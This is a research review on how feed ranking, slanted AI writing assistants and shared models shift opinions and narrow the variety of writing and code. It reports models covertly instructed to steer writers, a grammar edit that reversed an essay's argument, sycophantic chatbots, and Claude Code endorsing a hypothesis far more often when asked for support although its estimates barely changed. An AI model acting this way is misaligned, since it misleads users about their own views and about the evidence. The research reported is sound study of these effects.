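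Users who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Users who saw more of them ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties, but they measured the effect a day after the experiment and do not know how long it lasts.

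Users felt angrier or less angry while scrolling, depending on which posts they saw, but the survey afterwards showed no lasting change in their emotions. How calm or excited they felt did not change at either point. The researchers also found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. If that result holds up in larger studies, a platform could show fewer hostile posts without losing much business.

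The experiment also provides some evidence about unnoticed influence. Afterwards, 74.2 percent of participants said they had noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. The percentage is weak evidence by itself because it includes the control groups, who had no change in ranking to notice. Stronger evidence is that Piccardi and colleagues found nothing in participants' comments that they could trace to the change in their own feeds. Participants' attitudes moved slightly, and they apparently didn't know why. But this suggests only that they didn't notice a difference between one week's feed and the last. They may still have known in general that X makes them angry.

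Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the company's own ranking. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users to either the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three quarters of the 4,965 people in the main sample had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, so the researchers could study the effects of both starting and stopping its use.

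Switching from the chronological to the ranked feed affected people's political opinions. Of those who switched, 25 percent regarded the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime, and viewed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, less favourably. Across all the questions on policy and current events, opinion shifted in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues could just rule out an effect of this size on Facebook, so the positive and null findings are closer than they sound.

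Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, as people who switched held much the same opinions as those who stayed. About three times as many people took part in this half of the experiment, so a lack of data can't explain the result. The feed did not significantly change people's party allegiance or affective polarisation in either half.

Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, and it raised the share of conservative posts more than that of liberal ones. People new to it began following conservative activists. Posts from followed accounts still appear in the chronological feed, so turning the ranking off may not undo its effect. If the same is true of Facebook, the null results from 2020 do not show that ranking never influenced anyone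 there. However, the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may have differed from the rest in ways that made them easier to influence. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for personality.

The ranking also raised the conservative share of the political posts that both political camps saw. For Democrats, the share was 5.4 percent in the chronological feed and 9.3 percent in the ranked one. For Republicans and independents, it was 52.4 and 54.2 percent. So although every user had a personal feed, the biases did not cancel out as they did among the 10,000 independent advisers in the earlier example. Opinions seem to have shifted mainly among Republicans and independents.

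The experiment can't establish where the tilt came from, and so whether this is a case of ordinary operation. Musk already owned the platform and would endorse Trump a year later. But Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the ranking already favoured right-wing posts when Twitter introduced it in 2016, under different owners. Such a tilt could arise without anyone intending it, for example if one side's posts attract more replies.

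### What experiments on individual feeds leave out

All these experiments changed the feeds of a small number of people and left everyone else's the same. This allows a clean comparison, but the results leave out any effect on society as a whole.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a ranked feed makes its user 1 degree colder towards the other party, and that living in a society where nearly everyone has a ranked feed makes each person another 4 degrees colder, whatever feed they use. An experimenter gives some users a chronological feed. They are still 4 degrees colder than they would be in a society without ranking, and the users who keep the ranked feed are 5 degrees colder. The experiment measures the 1-degree difference between the groups, although abolishing ranking for everyone would eventually change attitudes by 5 degrees.

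The result would also be 1 degree if ranking had no society-wide effect, or if it made society as a whole slightly friendlier, in which case the experiment would overstate the harm. So we can't infer the size or even the direction of the society-wide effect from this result.

Such an effect is plausible. Milli and colleagues point out that people who want attention may learn to write the kind of post that the ranking rewards. Those posts then appear in everyone's feed, including the chronological ones. Iyer notes that participants who had a chronological feed in 2020 were often reading posts by friends who still had a ranked one, and who had presumably found some of their material there.

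Most participants had used these platforms for years, and Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that a three-month experiment can't measure effects that had built up before it began. They looked for differences between newer and longer-standing users and found none, which is weak evidence against a large accumulated effect.

A better test would change the feeds of whole communities and compare them with other communities. If everybody in a town or a large circle of friends had a chronological feed, their posts to one another would change as well. They would still see posts from outside, though, and national politicians would go on writing for the rest of the country. An experiment on that scale would also need the platform's help, which companies rarely give, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The browser extension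 that Piccardi and colleagues built works without that help, but it can change only what one person sees, not what other people write. EU law requires the largest platforms to assess some risks to society, but they can do that without running such an experiment.

### Fears that outran the evidence

People worried about social media can rely too heavily on these limits to support their concerns. Nobody has found the effects that the experiments could not have detected, and earlier predictions about feeds have often been wrong.

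An essay on the ethics of future AI from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, criticises two warnings about online influence. In the 2000s and early 2010s, Cass Sunstein and the activist Eli Pariser warned that personalised media would shut people up in echo chambers or filter bubbles, where they would meet only views like their own. The essay argues that such predictions treated what the technology could do as what it was bound to do. Later, Shoshana Zuboff feared that companies that target advertisements at individuals would be able to control people like puppets. The essay objects that this fear relied on the advertising industry's own sales claims, even though research had found that microtargeted advertising has modest effects, if any.

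The same essay defends early warnings in another field. Researchers showed that machine learning could discriminate against minorities before institutions had adopted it everywhere, and the essay partly credits them for the damage so far being smaller than readers of their research might have expected. So a fear that doesn't come true may still have been worth voicing. Saying the same about filter bubbles would require evidence that the warnings led platforms to change their feeds and that the bubbles would otherwise have formed.

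Nyhan and colleagues found that in 2020 the typical American Facebook user got about half of what they saw from like-minded sources and about 15 percent from the other side. Only a fifth of users got more than three quarters from like-minded sources, but 231 million people in the United States used Facebook every month, so that fifth was more than 45 million people.

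## Writing assistants: suggestions that change opinions

Unlike a feed, a writing assistant can influence people through what they write as well as what they read. When someone pauses while typing an email, a few grey words appear after the cursor, which the writer can accept by pressing a key or dismiss by typing on. Older systems suggested only one to three words, since a longer suggestion could take more time to read than to type. Language models can complete whole sentences, including ones that express opinions.

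### How a suggested sentence could change a mind

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two thirds of them had an assistant built on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Whenever a writer paused for three quarters of a second, the program sent the unfinished text to the model, along with a hidden instruction to argue for one side. A suggestion then appeared letter by letter, as if a co-author were typing.

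Afterwards, 45 percent of the people whose assistant praised social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. Assistants that criticised social media shifted opinions about as far the other way. Each shift was roughly 0.2 standard deviations. On average, participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

A suggestion can change someone's mind by containing a good argument, but writing down a view may also affect the writer. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports three possible explanations from Sterling Williams-Ceci, a Cornell University doctoral student who led later experiments on this. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written (cognitive dissonance). They may infer what they think from what they wrote, much as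 an observer would (self-perception). Or the arguments they have just worked with may come to mind more easily when someone asks for their opinion (biased scanning).

Psychologists have long tested whether writing changes attitudes by asking people to write an essay against their own view. In a replication across many laboratories, people who wrote such an essay changed their attitudes compared with people who wrote a neutral one, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Investigators at University of Toulouse Detail Findings in Psychological Science* (2024). Giving people more choice about whether to write the essay made no significant difference, although dissonance theory predicts it should. So there is good evidence that writing can change attitudes, but the best-known explanation is in doubt.

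### Two experiments with slanted assistants

Several members of the 2023 team took part in a larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026). It consisted of two experiments with 2,582 people in all. The researchers preregistered both, recording their plans in advance.

In the first study, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing unaided. The final survey mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to hide the study's purpose.

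In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions, now from GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. When one participant typed "In my view", the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty violates the US Constitution, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

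People who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale, where 3 meant "not sure". In the second experiment, their opinions shifted from the answers they had given earlier, while the opinions of people who wrote unaided did not.

Using the assistant also had a stronger effect than reading its arguments as a list, which suggests that writing with the suggestions has an effect beyond that of the arguments themselves. But the two groups differed in more than how they wrote. One group saw the list once, before starting, while the other kept getting suggestions that fitted the sentence in progress. The groups may also have differed in how closely they read.

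In the first experiment, about 30 percent of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. They were not a random group, but Jakesch and colleagues had found that people who disagreed with an assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. Those who accepted none therefore probably started further from the assistant's position, which would make a shift towards it harder to find.

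Roughly three quarters of users called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. These answers suggest that the influence went unnoticed. The question about balance was poorly worded, though, because someone can find arguments reasonable while seeing that they all favour one side. In the 2023 experiment, which used the same wording, only 10 percent of people noticed an imbalance when the suggestions supported their view, compared with 30 percent when the suggestions contradicted it.

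### Writers who felt in control

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens while people write with a slanted assistant of the same type. Nineteen people used one, then watched a replay of their session and explained what they had been thinking when a suggestion appeared. The researchers also reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, including 462 by people who had no assistant.

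Suggestions appeared within a second or two of a pause, often before writers had worked out what they wanted to say. Writers then began evaluating the suggestions instead of composing their own text. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one said. They tended to accept text they broadly agreed with, then reword it or add an example from their own lives. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing.

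Participants felt fully in control because they could reject or edit anything. One said they had not been influenced, since they had turned some suggestions down. Another had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Participants did control each sentence, but not which ideas the assistant raised. Similarly, travel agents in the early 1980s could book any flight on the screen but had little reason to look at the next screen.

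Three of the 19 participants found the assistant a constant intrusion, and one of them typed fast enough to stop suggestions from appearing.

The recorded sessions are consistent with this. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6 percent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 percent of the finished text in that group. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of covering it, and still had 1.65 times the odds when text accepted from the assistant was excluded.

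At least part of this association comes from the assistant influencing the writer, because the 2023 researchers assigned the favourable and critical assistants at random and the two groups wrote about clearly different topics. Some of it could also run in the other direction, since an assistant continues whatever the writer has begun. The assistant's influence on topics may also explain how people who accepted none of the suggestions could still change their opinions, since they could adopt an idea without using the suggested words.

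### Ordinary assistants and the impression a writer makes

In all these experiments, researchers told the assistant which side to take. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) gave Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT no such instruction in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with three political propositions, and for each one listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. One of the models then produced another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's own text, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion.

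Writers changed the AI paragraph in only 23 percent of cases. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63 percent of cases, and about half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better.

Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had played any part. On a scale from 0 to 100, writers with AI help seemed 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions, and their paragraphs seemed 23.4 points more informative. They also came across as friendlier and less angry. The odds that a reader put a writer in a higher education bracket were about five times as high. These changes were smaller but still present when the model had the writer's full paragraph to rewrite.

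Most writers liked the idea of AI making them clearer but disliked it making them seem more extreme. Röttger and colleagues therefore recruited 669 new writers and showed some of them notices about such effects before they edited and again before they chose. The notices didn't change how often people edited the AI text or how often they preferred it. Including another experiment, the research on impressions involved 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers.

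Writers are therefore unlikely to have had this preference because they did not know that AI tends to exaggerate. They may have decided that a clearer paragraph was worth some exaggeration. Or they may have accepted that AI exaggerates in general but not seen it in the paragraph in front of them, and the notice did not help them see it there.

The further experiment shows why the problem is hard to remove. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly help. A program that selected the least distorting of several drafts cut the exaggeration by more than half, but writers then preferred the AI version in only 48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9 percent. The qualities people liked and disliked tended to occur together. Developers train models to produce text that people rate highly, so the exaggeration could arise and persist without anyone wanting it.

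This is closer to ordinary operation than anything in the airline case, because the models did what writers asked and the writers approved the results. The AI assistance also affected readers. In a game with real money, readers entrusted 1.56 pence more of a 20-pence stake to writers who had used AI. In a separate experiment, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than unaided ones. This advantage was concentrated in paragraphs where AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, with no significant difference in persuasion where the change was small.

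Widely used writing assistants can make the two sides of a debate look further apart than they are, without pushing everybody towards the same side. If the assistants make supporters of a policy seem more strongly in favour and opponents more strongly against, the average opinion that readers encounter may stay the same.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found a change in the opposite direction. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a chatbot however they liked. Essays that took no side were 69 percent more common among people who had the chatbot write much of the essay than among people who wrote alone. The chatbot may not have caused the whole difference, because these heavy users chose to rely on it, and people with no firm opinion may be quicker to do that. In Röttger's study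 everyone had to state a position first, which may be why the models strengthened positions there instead of diluting them. The heavy users did notice some difference, rating their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote alone.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models edit 86 essays that students had written about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Even when told only to correct the grammar, the models sometimes changed the argument. One student had written that the advantages of these cars did not outweigh the disadvantages. In the corrected version, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. In general the edits pushed the essays towards supporting self-driving cars, although nobody had asked for that. An unplanned tilt shared across many essays would matter at scale, and it also reduces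 variety among writers. But the students never saw the edits, so the study can't show whether their opinions would have changed.

### Whether warnings help

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before they started writing that the assistant was biased, and told others right after they finished. Neither measure reduced the shift in opinion. This surprised the researchers, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

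Many proposed rules would require something weaker, a label saying that a text or chatbot is AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans, who read AI-written messages about public policies. Some were told that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were.

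*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with a chatbot. Support for a policy rose 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label and 13.1 points among those who saw one. The data ruled out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction, and 97.8 percent of people who saw the label remembered it.

More detailed warnings can change what people think of a system without changing what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found this when it tested warnings about a chatbot that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. This may be because people readily believe a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

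People aren't necessarily irrational if an argument persuades them just as much when it is labeled as AI-written. A good argument for letting colleges pay student athletes is still good when a machine writes it. The failure of the warnings about autocomplete is more troubling, because those participants had learned that the suggestions were slanted, which gave them a reason to think harder about the other side.

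*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that disclosure did reduce persuasion when it told people that the chatbot intended to persuade them. But an ordinary assistant has no such intention to disclose. Its maker could publish which way its suggestions tend to lean, though the autocomplete experiment gives little reason to expect that this would protect users. The argument for holding someone else responsible for an influence was that people can't discount what they don't notice. If people also fail to discount a bias they know about, the argument applies to them too. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning beside each suggestion when it appears would work better.

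### From slanted assistants to ordinary ones

Whether ordinary assistants change their users' opinions depends partly on how much they lean toward one side of an issue without being told to. *IssueBench* (2025) defines issue bias as a consistent tendency to express a particular stance on an issue, and measures it by giving models large numbers of realistic writing tasks. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method for the Swedish election of September 2026, giving six models 77 kinds of writing task on each of 107 policy propositions.

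When the request did not call a policy good or bad, ChatGPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the propositions. Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of the proposition on 50, and DeepSeek did so on 38. These figures probably exaggerate the models' bias, because a supposedly neutral request could ask for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and a model that argues for adoption is then following the request.

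Two propositions about gender are more revealing, because supporting one is progressive and supporting the other is conservative. Grok leaned against introducing a third legal gender and strongly in favour of repealing the existing law on gender recognition, so it took the conservative side on both. The other five models on average leaned in favour of both propositions, which suggests that they were partly favouring whatever was proposed. Another AI model classified all the texts, and Bruinsma and colleagues had not yet finished checking its classifications against human judgments.

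When a request did state a side, all six models usually took it. Jakesch and colleagues had seen the same tendency in GPT-3, which began to follow writers who argued strongly against its assigned view. They had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to keep the model arguing for that view. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, so it would probably steer people mainly when they haven't made up their minds, and otherwise help them say what they already think, perhaps more forcefully.

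The size and direction of the opinion shifts therefore don't carry over to ordinary assistants. Bhat and colleagues caution that the effects on opinion may depend on the assistant being opinionated. The way suggestions interrupt a writer may well carry over, because it depends on when and where they appear. The feeling of control may well carry over too, because it comes from being able to reject or edit suggestions.

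No one knows how long the shifts last, either. The experiments measured opinions soon after the writing task, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the change in theirs was probably temporary. But participants used the assistant once, while many people use one every day. Repeated use might renew a brief effect or build up a lasting one, or people might learn to ignore the suggestions. Mor Naaman, a member of the research team, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to change the result of an election. That many votes might be enough, but the experiments measured opinions on single issues. To change an election, the shifts would have to last until polling day, affect how people vote and mostly favour the same side.

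Researchers could test an ordinary writing assistant by first measuring which way it leans on several dozen issues. They would then randomly assign people to write with or without it for a few weeks, and survey everyone's opinions beforehand, immediately afterwards and some months later. If opinions moved towards the assistant's position on the issues where it leaned, and did not change on the issues where it was balanced, the assistant would be the likely cause. The survey should also record how extreme and how confident people's opinions are, because an assistant that follows each writer's own view could harden opinions on both sides without changing the average. It should ask separately whether the suggestions were reasonable and whether they were balanced.

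Such a trial would have to be large. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 400 people in each for an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, the size that Jakesch and colleagues found. The number grows with the inverse square of the effect, so a shift a quarter as large requires sixteen times as many people, about 6,300 in each group. Measuring opinions beforehand would reduce these numbers somewhat. A university would find it hard to recruit that many people, but a company whose assistant has millions of users would need only a small fraction of them.

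Even then, the people without an assistant would still read emails, articles and posts that others had written with one. Röttger and colleagues found that such texts can persuade readers more than unaided writing does. As with the feed experiments, comparing the two groups would not measure that influence.

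## Shared models and the narrowing of what people produce

AI can improve each person's writing and still make everyone's writing more alike. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote alone. A second group could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five such ideas, but nobody could copy and paste them.

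Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had used AI. Stories by writers who could get up to five AI ideas scored 8.1 percent higher on novelty than unaided ones, and 9 percent higher on usefulness, which included how publishable they seemed. Writers who had scored lowest on an earlier word test of creativity gained the most, while the highest scorers gained little or nothing.

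The stories written with access to AI ideas were also more similar to each other. Stories written without AI covered a range of about 8 points on a 100-point similarity scale, and access to one AI idea moved a story 0.87 points closer to its group's average. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer has a reason to use AI but readers get a narrower range of stories if everyone does. The narrowing isn't a fault in any single story, and someone who reads only one sees only the improvement.

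### Measuring variety

To compare large numbers of texts, researchers usually use a model to convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. They treat each list as an arrow and compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance, and the average distance over all pairs of texts measures how varied the collection is.

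Four stories make six pairs. The table shows three invented collections and a second measure, effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the texts differ.

| Collection | Distances between the six pairs | Average distance | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different stories | All 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Four different stories, closer together | All 0.4 | 0.4 | 3 |
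| Two different stories, each written twice | Two of 0, four of 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

Average distance can't distinguish the second collection from the third, although one contains four stories and the other only two. Effective rank distinguishes those two collections, but not the first from the second.

Embedding similarity can also reflect the length of texts as well as their meaning. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. With one widely used model, average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150. An earlier study by Liu had found that similarity among conservatives' comments rose by 0.0081 after ChatGPT's release, while similarity among liberals' comments changed much less. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81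 percent of the difference between the two groups remained. After correcting for length, they found no sign that ChatGPT had made comments on the two Reddit forums, or answers on Stack Exchange's technical question-and-answer sites, more alike.

The story experiment's result was more robust. It held with three different embedding models, but a common correction reversed it. This correction subtracts the average embedding from each text's embedding, then rescales the remainder to a standard length. Stories written with AI ideas were closer to the average, so their remainders were small and mostly noise, which the rescaling magnified.

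### How alike models' answers are

A model often gives similar answers when it gets the same request repeatedly. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. For the 25 models they analysed most closely, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Different models also gave similar answers to each other. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of them compared it to a river.

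Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity score of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Answers to different requests score about 0.1, but that is a poor baseline because answers to the same request share a topic and usually a tone, however original they are. Pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same request, scores exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

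The river metaphor for time appeared in 90 percent of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined from the earlier study, and in 80 percent of those they collected from 15 newer models. But people have used it since Heraclitus, and neither team had a matching set of human answers to compare with.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five datasets and found that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were more alike than people's in every comparison, though the difference ranged from small to very large. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined six comparisons with 1,017 participants and estimated that variety fell by 0.86 standard deviations when people worked with AI. That is a large effect, but it is based on few comparisons.

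How people use a model may matter as much as the model itself. In the story experiment, every request for an idea on a given topic used the same wording. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) describes a follow-up in which the ideas came from ten different AI personas, and the stories were as varied as those written without AI. So Bommasani and colleagues had some reason to think that personas could counter homogenization. But someone has to set up the personas, and a user who sees one good answer has little reason to wonder what other users received.

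### Writing and speech since ChatGPT

Outside the laboratory, the clearest evidence of convergence concerns writing style. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 780,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. The study scored each text for complexity and measured how much the scores varied from month to month. Variation declined in all three collections after ChatGPT's release, though it had already been declining among the abstracts. The share of AI-written text also helped predict later changes in variation for the stories and abstracts, but the study found no such link for the news articles.

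An experiment by Sourati and colleagues supports the idea that AI contributed. Three models polished texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed, and the variation in complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent. The researchers concluded that the core content survived, mainly because the embeddings of the original and polished versions were very similar. But similar embeddings are weak evidence that any particular claim survived. The model that reversed the essay's argument during a grammar correction changed only a few words, and a change that small could easily have little effect on an embedding.

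Abdulhai and colleagues found that when students revised their own work, they made smaller changes than AI models did, and their changes went in various directions instead of one. The study also included reviews for a 2026 machine learning conference, 21 percent of which were written or heavily edited by AI. The AI-assisted reviews gave scores a full point higher on average and put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance. Reviewers who relied on AI may have been more lenient anyway, but if AI caused the difference, it changed the standards for judging research as well as the prose of the reviews.

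People have also picked up words from chatbots and used them in speech. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted conversation. In science and technology podcasts, "delve", a word early ChatGPT used often, became 44 percent more common than they estimated it would have been without ChatGPT. They also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with an AI that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When the players later described new pictures without the AI, they used its word in 58 percent of cases and the alternative in 23 percent.

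Use of "delve" then fell below its expected level, while "boast" and "meticulous" stayed above theirs. The fall coincided with a new ChatGPT model and with growing public awareness that the word was a sign of AI writing. If awareness caused the fall, people can resist some influences once they recognise them, even though warnings failed to counter the slanted suggestions. But avoiding a word is easier than noticing that an idea never came up.

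### Topics that disappear in post-training

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) looked for such missing ideas by comparing base language models, which are trained to predict text, with their post-trained versions, which are also taught to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. They gave eight families of open models 64 wordings of a request for a solution to climate change and sorted the answers into 48 topics.

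Post-training narrowed the range of ideas in the models' answers, and the range was narrower still in larger models. The odds that a large post-trained model mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times those of the smaller base version. If the base model mentioned it in 10 percent of answers, for example, the larger model would do so in about 83 percent. Alternative economic systems, social and political approaches, and nuclear energy became less common, although some leading commercial models mentioned nuclear energy more often. In answers about poverty and homelessness, retraining and universal basic income became more common, while reform of landlords' practices became less common. Basic income is a large economic change, so the shift was not simply from political solutions to technical ones.

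The comparison supports post-training as a cause, but some of the narrowing may be an improvement. Many of the requests asked for one "concrete" solution in a single sentence. One base model proposed "a social and environmental transformation at a societal level", which is too vague to meet that request. A model that has learned to follow instructions should give fewer answers like that.

Peter and colleagues worry that homogenization removes valuable topics, but they don't consider it bad in itself, since post-training also removes toxic and inaccurate text. They acknowledge that someone has to decide which topics are valuable. There may be no neutral choice, as with the order of flights on a booking screen. A model specialised in climate questions preserved the most variety, and asking general models to brainstorm first helped somewhat.

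### Similar code, different solutions

Form is easier to separate from content in computer code than in prose, because two programs can solve a problem the same way with completely different variable names. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) used this to study Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a set task. The study covers 61,565 public submissions to 285 competitions between 2019 and mid-2026.

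Machine learning programs often use random numbers, for instance to split data into two parts, and a programmer can make the results repeatable by setting a starting number, or seed. Almost any number will do, but many programmers choose 42 as a joke, because it is the answer to the ultimate question in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. AI assistants seem to have made 42 a near-universal default. When ChatGPT was released, about 42 percent of submissions that set a seed used 42 at least once, and by May 2026 the share was 91.9 percent. It had been rising by 0.3 percentage points a month before the release and rose by about 1.2 points a month afterwards.

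Burtch then compared whole programs, after removing comments and hiding the seeds. One measure counted the words and symbols in the code and gave more weight to rare ones. The other used embeddings from a model trained to find code by what it does. To check that they measured different things, Burtch wrote 25 test programs that combined five methods with five ways of naming variables. The average distances between them were:

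| Pair of test programs | Distance in wording | Distance in approach |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different methods, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The wording of real submissions became more similar after ChatGPT's release. The trend in the distance between them changed by 0.0017 a month, which adds up to about 0.07 over three and a half years, from a starting distance of about 0.78. Effective rank for wording also fell, but neither measure showed a significant change in approach. Contestants who had competed before ChatGPT followed the same pattern, so newcomers who relied on AI can't account for it.

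The finding about approach is less secure than the one about wording. The 95 percent confidence interval for the monthly change in distance runs from a fall of 0.0021 to a rise of 0.0006, so approaches could have converged as fast as wording did. That measure also used the correction that reversed the result of the story experiment. Effective rank does not use that correction and gives stronger evidence, since its interval excludes a fall of more than about 1 from a level of 25 over the same period. But it can miss a change in which all the solutions move slightly closer together. Competitions with more signs of AI use had slightly more similar approaches, though the link was about half as strong as for wording.

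The code suggests why form might converge when content does not. Variable names, choice of libraries, and commands for loading and plotting data converged, but the choice of machine learning algorithms did not. Burtch attributes this to what people delegate. A contestant may tell the assistant which algorithm to use but not how to load the data, so the assistant uses its default. Kaggle also rewards contestants for doing something different. A programmer at work who only wants a bug fixed may leave the method to the assistant as well.

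The study warns against treating surface similarity as evidence that people think alike. This warning applies to much of the evidence on prose, including the decline in stylistic variation and the spread of "delve". Treating varied style as evidence that people think differently can also be a mistake, because people can express the same idea in many styles.

Even if researchers delegated their analysis entirely to AI, their methods might not converge. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied. Over 20 runs each, Codex's methods were about as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. However, Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95 percent of its runs,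 so its methods varied mostly in other choices. Varied methods also did not guarantee independent conclusions. When the instructions asked for results that supported the hypothesis, Claude Code endorsed it in 90 percent of runs, up from 10 percent, although its estimates hardly changed.

### When less variety is a loss

It harms nobody that most programmers chose 42, and shared conventions make code easier for strangers to read. In the story experiment, AI brought the least creative writers' work up to the level of the most creative, which matters to people who have something to say but struggle to write it. Whether the loss of variety outweighs such gains depends on what purpose the variety served.

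Suppose ten research teams are looking for a treatment, and each tries a different approach with a 20 percent chance of success. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Now suppose an assistant recommends one approach with a 30 percent chance of success, and all ten teams adopt it, so they all succeed or all fail. Each team is more likely to succeed than before, and the average number of successful teams rises from two to three, but the chance that anyone finds a treatment falls to 30 percent.

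The loss is serious when one success is enough for everybody, as in medical research, but the shared assistant is better when each person needs their own success, as when ten people write to ten landlords. The example is exaggerated, because teams rarely follow advice so uniformly and can change course after a failure.

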